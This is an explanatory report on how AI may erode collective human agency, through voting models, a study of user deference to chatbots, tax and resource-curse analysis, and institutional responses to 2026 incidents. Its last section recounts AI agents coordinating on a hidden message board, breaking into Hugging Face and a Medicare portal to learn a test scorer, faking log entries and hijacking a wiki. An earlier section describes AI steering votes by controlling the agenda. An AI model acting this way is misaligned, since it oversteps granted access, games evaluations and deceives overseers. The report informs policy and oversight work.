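A tenant who sends an AI delegate to contest an eviction gives up part of a decision but may gain power, while a town council that lets an AI system write its budget may lose power without noticing. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US policy research organisation, offer a way to measure whether groups gain or lose power in this way. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. They focus on collective human agency, which *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary on the study in The Washington Stand, describes as humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment.

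### Who can decide in a group

In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if the group adopts whatever the coalition's members agree on, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

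Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, so no proposal can pass unless all its members support it. Whether people belong to the decisive coalitions matters most, because the number of coalitions can be misleading on its own. A committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, but that coalition includes everyone, and each member has a veto.

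An organisation can remove people from a decision by automating it, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. Suppose the five-person committee hears benefit claims and hands the routine ones, 95 per cent of the total, to software. No group of people is then decisive for those claims. Retirements can have a similar effect if nobody replaces the members who leave. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three when three members remain, and to one when only one remains. The committee has then reached the model's end state, but with a person in charge, so the model can also be used to detect power concentrating in a few people.

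AI systems can also gain votes of their own, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement. Suppose AI systems join the five people with one vote each, and the committee still decides by majority:

| AI votes | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions of people only | People the AI systems need if they vote together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 10 | 10 | – |
| **2** | 4 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
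| **4** | 5 | 126 | 1 | 1 |
| **6** | 6 | 462 | 0 | 0 |

With six AI votes, five people who all agree can decide nothing without AI support. The growth of the minimal coalitions from three members to six could therefore be mistaken for a spread of power. If the six systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they act as one voter with six votes, and that voter is the only minimal coalition. Systems from rival developers might disagree, and people could then form majorities with some of them. In this model, unlike in the race models, competition between developers would protect people.

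### How the agenda can decide the vote

AI agenda control is harder to notice, because people keep all the votes while AI chooses what they vote on. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must pick one of three plans. Ana prefers A to B and B to C, Ben prefers B to C and C to A, and Carla prefers C to A and A to B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the majority preferences run in a circle. If the voters compare two plans and then put the winner against the remaining one, the order determines the result:

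| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| **B beats C** | A beats B | A |
| **C beats A** | B beats C | B |
| **A beats B** | C beats A | C |

An AI system that sets the order of votes therefore picks the plan, even when voters think ahead. If the first vote is between A and B, these voters know that A would then lose to C, whereas B would beat C. The first vote is really a choice between C and B, so B wins. The system can still produce any result by choosing a different order.

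Such circles are uncommon in small groups. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a circle arises in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. An AI system could also steer the result without a circle, by leaving options out. If it forwarded three of ten plans, it could hold back the seven that most voters would have preferred, and the vote on the other three would still be fair. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the missing options. Counting coalitions only for the plans on the ballot would also miss the problem, so researchers would have to ask whether people could still adopt a plan that the AI system had left out.

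Boudreaux argues that people might never regain control because AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive. The voting model supports only part of this argument. A coalition that is decisive for every choice also decides whether to change the voting rules, so nobody can vote it out. Outside the model, people can strike, go to court or switch machines off, and their chances of regaining control depend on how much leverage they still have.

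### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, provides evidence on individuals. Two of those colleagues also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

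One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three patterns. It rated potential rather than actual distortion because a transcript seldom shows a user's real values or what the user did next. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

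| Pattern | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| **Distorted value judgements** | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| **Distorted actions** | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

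These rates are low, but 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In some severe cases, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them with little or no change.

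The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. Training a model only to please users could therefore encourage deference. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged deference.

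Among rated conversations, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. But the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The study can't show how much Claude changed people's lives. It examines each conversation in isolation, covers one company's product and has no comparison group. The ratings are imprecise. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but by that measure a severe case rated as moderate counts as a match. Two raters choosing at random among the four levels would be that close 62.5 per cent of the time. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since many users would never return to tell Claude about it.

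### From individual deference to competing teams

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with human-AI teams, and they use these teams to link individual deference to AI with gradual disempowerment. Suppose one newspaper editor lets an AI system judge which stories matter, and her paper outsells a rival whose editor decides for himself. Readers then get more news that reflects neither editor's values. If this happened across many industries, important work could reflect less and less of what people care about, even though people still did some of it.

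For this to happen, the teams must outcompete people working alone, and their members must defer to AI on questions of value. The resulting distortions must also point in similar directions, because random ones would partly cancel out. That is plausible when millions of people consult the same few models, but the study measures only how much people defer. It finds most deference in private life, where there is little commercial competition, and very little in software development, where competition is intense. Deference and competition do overlap in careers, which were among the more common subjects on which users handed over actions, but the study has no data on whether deferential workers or firms did better than others. Extending the argument from individuals to competing teams is therefore reasonable as a hypothesis, but it has little direct support so far.

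### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all agency and control in return, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems.

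Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held this view. His reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, distinguishes AI governing society from AI completing a task. He opposes AI government for the same reason he opposes autocracy. Even if it produced faster or better decisions, it would sacrifice legitimacy and self-determination. He expects large benefits from AI on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, but thinks society may want to limit AI's role in building its own successors and slow some uses that destroy jobs.

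His earlier remarks do not all fall on one side of this distinction. According to The Straits Times, he told The New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, which could refer to tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to people. That sounds more like government, although predicting something is different from recommending it. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that the idea of a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, and that some people there welcomed it while others did not.

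Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two questions increasingly hard to separate. One reason is agenda control, meaning influence over which options people vote on. Amodei has proposed using AI to gather citizens' opinions and help them find common ground, while people still make the political decisions. But an AI system that condenses 100,000 submissions into three proposals completes a task and also determines what people can vote for. Amodei's distinction therefore works much less well for preparing a political decision than for driving a car, where it works well.

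Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as Anthropic's. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed. The leaders' statements are therefore weak evidence of how differently their companies would behave, especially when a company that held back on automation could lose customers.

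### How delegation can increase control

People have always delegated, and often get more of what they want by doing so. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives up the steering but still chooses the destination, and someone who can't drive gains a new choice. People can also lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who forget how to navigate by the stars once they have satellite navigation.

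Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations that were once beyond him. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which AI increased people's self-reported capacity for action. It distinguishes long-term preferences from immediate desires that people often regret. For example, a student who asks an AI system for a finished essay at midnight may get what he wants that night without learning to write, which is what he enrolled to do.

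Delegation might also give citizens more political influence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that representatives learn little about what voters want from elections and polls, and that AI agents could convey much more. A shift worker who never has time for council meetings could use an agent to send detailed objections to a new road. She would gain influence if the agent reported her views accurately and the council had to answer them. If the agent guessed her views, or the council used another AI system to discard most submissions, she might feel better represented without gaining any influence.

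*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests judging such cases by what people can no longer do, since people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. For public decisions, the Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* would require an identifiable human authority and enough transparency for people to contest the result.

### Measuring whether people still decide

Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI advice, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. He cares more about trends than single measurements, because each step in handing decisions to AI can be reasonable even when the steps together leave nobody in charge.

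An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 AI recommendations, and doctors at both override nine, all of them wrong. At one hospital the AI system made 10 mistakes, so the doctors missed one. At the other it made 90, so they missed 81. Both hospitals have an override rate of 0.9 per cent, but only the first has effective human review. Managers could tell them apart by planting known errors under safe conditions and counting how many the doctors catch.

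It is easier to check whether reviewers have enough time. An official who must approve 600 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which is too little to read most files. Overrides must also take effect. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis. It would require the system to let her change the diagnosis and then to act on her version.

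None of these measures would detect agenda control. An organisation could test for it by having some staff list their own options before they see the AI system's, as Boudreaux tries to do, and then comparing their choices with those of other staff. User satisfaction would be a poor substitute, because people gave high ratings to the conversations in which they deferred to Claude. Asking users again a month later would reveal more of their regrets.

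Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, military operations and critical infrastructure. In the committee with five people and six AI systems, a rule could require at least three people in every majority. People could then block any proposal, but even if all five agreed, they would be one vote short of passing their own. Three people who approved every proposal would also satisfy the rule, so a regulator would need to check how carefully they reviewed the proposals.

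They also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people. A benefits office could process a sample of claims without AI each month and record how long the staff took and how many mistakes they made. If the results kept getting worse, the office would know it was losing the ability to take the work back, and it would still have experienced staff to train others.

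## States that no longer depend on their citizens' work

A benefits office that keeps experienced staff can take its work back from AI, but it still needs a government willing to pay the benefits. Governments have long had a financial reason to look after people, because taxes on work pay for much of what the state does. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could remove this reason. Governments and companies that earned their money from AI would gain little by investing in people, and might stop.

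The name comes from the resource curse, a theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to end up poorer and less democratic than comparable countries without them. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its income from such resources a rentier state, because it collects rents, which are payments for access to something valuable that it controls. This income gives the state less need to tax its citizens.

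### From tax revenue to political voice

A state that taxes wages collects more when its citizens earn more, so good schools, roads and courts partly pay for themselves. Suppose the state spends $10,000 on a training course that raises a worker's pay by $4,000 a year for 30 years. If it taxes the extra pay at 25%, it gets back $30,000. If AI can do the job more cheaply than the trained worker, the course doesn't raise the worker's pay and the state gets nothing back.

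The same dependence gives people leverage, since ministers who need their taxes may meet their demands even when doing so is expensive. Companies behave similarly. Drago and Laine mention Silicon Valley firms that offered free meals and laundry to skilled staff that rivals wanted to hire.

If AI does the work that citizens do now, the state has less reason to fund schools, and citizens have less to bargain with when it cuts school funding. Drago and Laine think this would affect even jobs that people prefer humans to do. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but nobody with money would have a reason to pay for the schools.

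Serving as soldiers has also given people leverage. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could carry weapons made of it, and this elite dominated. Later, whole armies of ordinary people carried iron weapons, and economic inequality fell. Automated forces could again let a small group win battles without much help from the population.

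Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives, but expect the incentives to shape society in the long run. Rivalry between states would strengthen them, because a country that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that didn't.

### If half of US labour taxes disappeared

In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about $4.9 trillion. Individual income tax brought in $2.4 trillion, payroll taxes $1.7 trillion and corporate income tax $0.5 trillion. Some of the individual income tax falls on investment and business income, but if three quarters of it falls on pay, taxes on labour come to $3.5 trillion, or 71 per cent of revenue.

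Now suppose AI takes over enough work to halve the taxes on labour:

| Trillions of dollars | 2024 | Half of labour taxes lost | Loss made up by taxing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxes on labour** | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| **Corporate income tax** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| **Other revenue** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | 4.9 | 3.15 | 4.9 |
| **Labour's share of revenue** | 71% | 56% | 36% |

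The loss of $1.75 trillion is about as large as the federal deficit in 2024, and the government would face it just as more people needed support. But the money companies stopped paying workers might reappear as profit. If the government taxed that profit as heavily as it had taxed pay, it would lose nothing. If it collected only half as much on each dollar, it would still be about $0.9 trillion short. The second case may be more realistic because, as *Position* points out, multinational technology companies can move ownership of software and other intangible assets to low-tax countries.

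Even a government that replaced all the lost revenue would depend on different taxpayers. Companies would provide 46 per cent of its revenue, up from about 10 per cent. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift like this, towards the revenue pattern of resource-rich states, as a sign that the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). But Norway and the DRC have nearly the same share and treat their citizens very differently, so the share alone is a poor guide to how people will fare.

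### What oil has done to democracy

The best-known evidence for a political resource curse is a 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross, with almost 4,000 citations according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. He estimated that oil alone lowered the score of a state as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a 10-point democracy scale. Exports of food and other farm products, which take far more workers to produce, had no such effect.

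That contrast fits Drago and Laine's argument, but Ross's test of the tax mechanism offers only modest support for it. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits, goods and services, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17 per cent. He also counted taxes on companies and taxes on people together, so his result doesn't show what happens when a state replaces one with the other.

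Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They gathered data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight showed the pattern the theory predicts. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no sign of a resource curse in a statistical model covering 163 countries up to 2006.

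Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They argue that comparing oil producers with their own past is misleading, because many became slightly more democratic while countries without oil became much more so. They also point out that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

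From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. The size of oil's effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the shift is dated to 1980, but by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. They also estimate that oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984.

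Other researchers doubt that oil has a general effect on democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run link between oil income per person and three measures of democracy and freedom. Smith and Waldner find that oil has hindered democracy mainly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

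The evidence best supports the narrow claim that oil money has helped some autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic. In their account of the 1970s, oil seems to have harmed democracy only once governments, rather than foreign firms, received most of the profit. This matters for AI because a state that taxed AI companies heavily would become more like a rentier state, while one that let them keep their profits would be short of money.

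Oil states also offer little support for the prediction that governments will stop investing in people. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, compared countries that became resource-rich after 1950 with countries that stayed resource-poor. On average, the newly rich countries had higher incomes, more education and fewer infant deaths than they would otherwise have had, while their progress towards democracy stalled. This pattern is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. But a state run largely by AI might not need the engineers, nurses and civil servants that oil states still needed.

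### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway used its oil money well. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry, on the advantages the country had before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

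Equatorial Guinea had none of these advantages. Between 1995 and 2014 it received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, but the president's circle controlled the money and most people remained extremely poor. In 2010, 109 of every 1,000 babies died in infancy, more than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

Oman complicates the comparison's apparent lesson that earlier institutions made the difference. It received about as much resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea and was also an autocracy, yet its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, attribute such generosity to rulers' fear of revolt. Good institutions may therefore matter more for giving people a say in government than for providing hospitals, since an autocrat who fears revolt may also provide those. Drago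 and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a state with AI surveillance and armed drones.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested how much institutions matter in 12 countries. They compared each country with a weighted mix of others that had followed a similar path but had not reached a peak in oil discoveries. After the peak, democracy was on average 8 per cent lower than in the matching mix. India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. Gabon also avoided harm, because political reforms followed its peak.

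These results support the view that strong democracies can resist the curse, though 12 countries are a small sample. Masi and Ricciuti also studied what happened after discoveries began to decline, when leaders may fight harder over what is left. AI income might keep growing, so a government could be tempted to ignore its citizens for much longer.

### Rights won by stopping work

Norway shows that a country can protect its people if it builds good institutions before the money arrives. Many countries would still need new institutions for an economy with little paid work, and Sterri explains in *AI and the Transition Paradox* why these could be hard to win. He argues that workers gained welfare states, limits on working hours and even democracy through long struggles, mainly because they could stop production together. Rulers' fear of revolution also helped, especially after 1917, as did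 full employment, which made strikers hard to replace.

This creates what he calls the transition paradox. The more workers AI replaces, the more people need new protection and the less power they have to demand it. Dockworkers who lose their jobs to automated cranes, for example, need help most when a strike would no longer cost the port anything.

Sterri attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker the more optimistic view that countries spend more on health, education and social insurance as they grow richer because voters want these things. Strikes were not the only route to reform. Britain restricted children's factory work in 1833, although children had little bargaining power. But reform came from adults whose work the country still needed, and Sterri notes that governments taxed capital and land lightly even when organised labour was at its strongest. If he is right, waiting for mass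 unemployment before acting would be a serious mistake.

### Taxing AI use

*Position* proposes a token tax as an early measure, adding a percentage to what AI companies charge for tokens. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, even if the data centre were abroad. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens. If that failed, the company would pay a standard rate for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Researchers have not yet made the first two checks reliable, and a company running an open-weight model on its own computers could avoid all three.

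The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay nothing extra. The base might also be too small. For a 10 per cent tax to replace the $1.75 trillion in the US example, consumers would have to spend $17.5 trillion a year on tokens, about 60 per cent of US output in 2024.

A tax on consumers gives the government only a weak reason to keep people solvent. People without money can't buy the AI services it taxes, but if the government gives someone $100 and she spends all of it, tax included, on those services, the government gets back about $9. A government that cared only about revenue would keep the $100, so such payments would still depend on voters or the law.

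Other countries could interfere too. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs. *Position* suggests that groups of countries adopt the tax together, since countries that form a large market are harder to pressure.

### Owning AI and paying everyone

The state could instead own part of the AI economy, for example by having AI companies pay some of their taxes in shares. A fund of $300,000 per person, roughly what Norway has, would pay each person $1,000 a month at a 4 per cent return. A US fund on that scale would need about $100 trillion, more than three years of national output, so it would have to start early or benefit from enormous growth in the value of AI companies.

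A public fund can pay citizens from its returns without needing new money every year, but a government can still keep those returns. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not residents' annual dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so. A constitution could protect the payment as well. Or each person could own shares directly, so that a government would have to confiscate private property to stop the income. Such shares might have to be unsellable, or people in debt would lose them.

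Company promises are a weaker substitute. Drago and Laine point out that OpenAI originally planned to cap profits and share anything above the cap with the world, but by 2025 it was restructuring to remove the cap.

A guaranteed income needs a source of funding. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed paying for a basic income by taxing companies and property. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost the United States about $4.1 trillion a year, more than four fifths of federal revenue in 2024. Once payments began, their main protection would be that almost every voter received one and would notice a cut.

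### Whether elections and courts are enough

Pensions are good evidence that votes can protect people who don't work. Retired people cannot strike, yet democracies keep paying them, and politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. Norway, India and Colombia also suggest that a functioning democracy can survive a new source of state income. A government that doesn't need workers may still need to win the next election, and a court can order it to pay what the law promises.

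Pensioners no longer work, but they have allies in current workers, who pay for pensions partly because they expect to receive them later, and who can strike if the government breaks its promise. Norway still gets about 70 per cent of state revenue from sources other than oil, and people still do most of the state's work. No country has yet tested whether elections and courts can restrain a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

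Sterri doubts that they could do so for long. Unemployed people might not agree on what to demand, and might blame immigrants or foreign powers instead. If somebody tried to take away their vote, they could not strike or mutiny to resist. Courts have a similar weakness, because judges depend on officials and police to carry out their orders. A constitutional right to an income would therefore be safer if people won it while strikes still worked, and if the officials enforcing it were humans who could refuse an order to ignore the court.

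## How institutions responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

Courts and governments have already had to deal with AI systems acting outside anyone's control. In mid-2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. People still staffed every agency and court that responded, so oversight was easier than it would be in an AI-dominant society.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent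 had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

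| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | An OpenAI agent in training leaves a note for other agents |
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| **19 June** | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal, and the government does not notice |
| **5 July** | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| **11 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
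| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| **19–21 July** | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it tells Hugging Face and the public |
| **12 August** | OpenAI has recorded the Medicare breach by this date |
| **26 August** | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare |
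| **19 September** | The news reaches the Australian prime minister's office |
| **24 September** | Australians learn of the breach |
| **30 September** | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| **16 November** | California sues OpenAI |

The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face within five days because the company detected it. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face had to report the attack to the police without naming a culprit.

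The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The remaining 14 days passed while the government handled the report. OpenAI had emailed a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message about a day and a half later, and they took until 15 September to confirm the weakness.

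On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published advice about the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government portal five weeks before the advice was published, but the government did not learn of this until seven weeks after publication. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach.

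OpenAI also failed to share information internally. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in late May. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, but the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

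### Who can compel what

Some responses are legally binding, while others depend on voluntary cooperation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the table is the US consumer protection agency.

| Response | What others can compel | Deadline | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
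| **EU AI Act** | Documents, access to models, corrective measures | Incident reports "without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Embedded assessors** | Nothing beyond the agreement | None in law | The assessor can object publicly |
| **California's lawsuit** | Evidence and, if the state wins, safer testing | Up to the court | Penalties for defying a court order |
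| **FTC investigation** | Documents and testimony | Set in each demand | The FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand |
| **White House accord** | Nothing | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No legal penalty |
| **Paris Call** | Nothing | None | No legal penalty |

### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the reasoning behind the law is that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

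California's AI safety law sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists reportable events, such as a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. California decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). METR found that agents had faked some entries in their own logs, which might seem to fall under the clause on deception, but the fakes it saw were small in scale.

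If California's law had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Australia would have depended on California to pass it on. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI, which once opposed the bill, now wants the state to require monitoring of models for this kind of break-in during training and testing.

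The European Commission has stronger powers, described in WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. They took effect on 2 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The unit that uses them has 36 people, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has filed a report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report promptly.

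The prospect of fines may still have encouraged early disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to officials cited by The Financial Express. Anthropic's Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests. Australia, which was a victim, had no such warning. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had probably not yet found the Medicare breach when it briefed the Commission.

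### Assessors inside the laboratories

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was an early test of outside investigation. OpenAI first invited three researchers for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more records, including about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI chose the period they would examine, which ended on 13 July, before the agents took control of one of its own research clusters. It also excluded its internal investigation and planned fixes from the inquiry, and it could redact non-public information.

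Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which took no payment for the inquiry but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because the inspector would not need an invitation.

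Later agreements give assessors more continuous access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In mid-November OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

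In a November review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of the basis for METR's own estimate of the speed-up. Assessors such as METR can warn the public, but they have no legal power to stop a test.

### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for more information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta's later complaint alleges that OpenAI sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.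 OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

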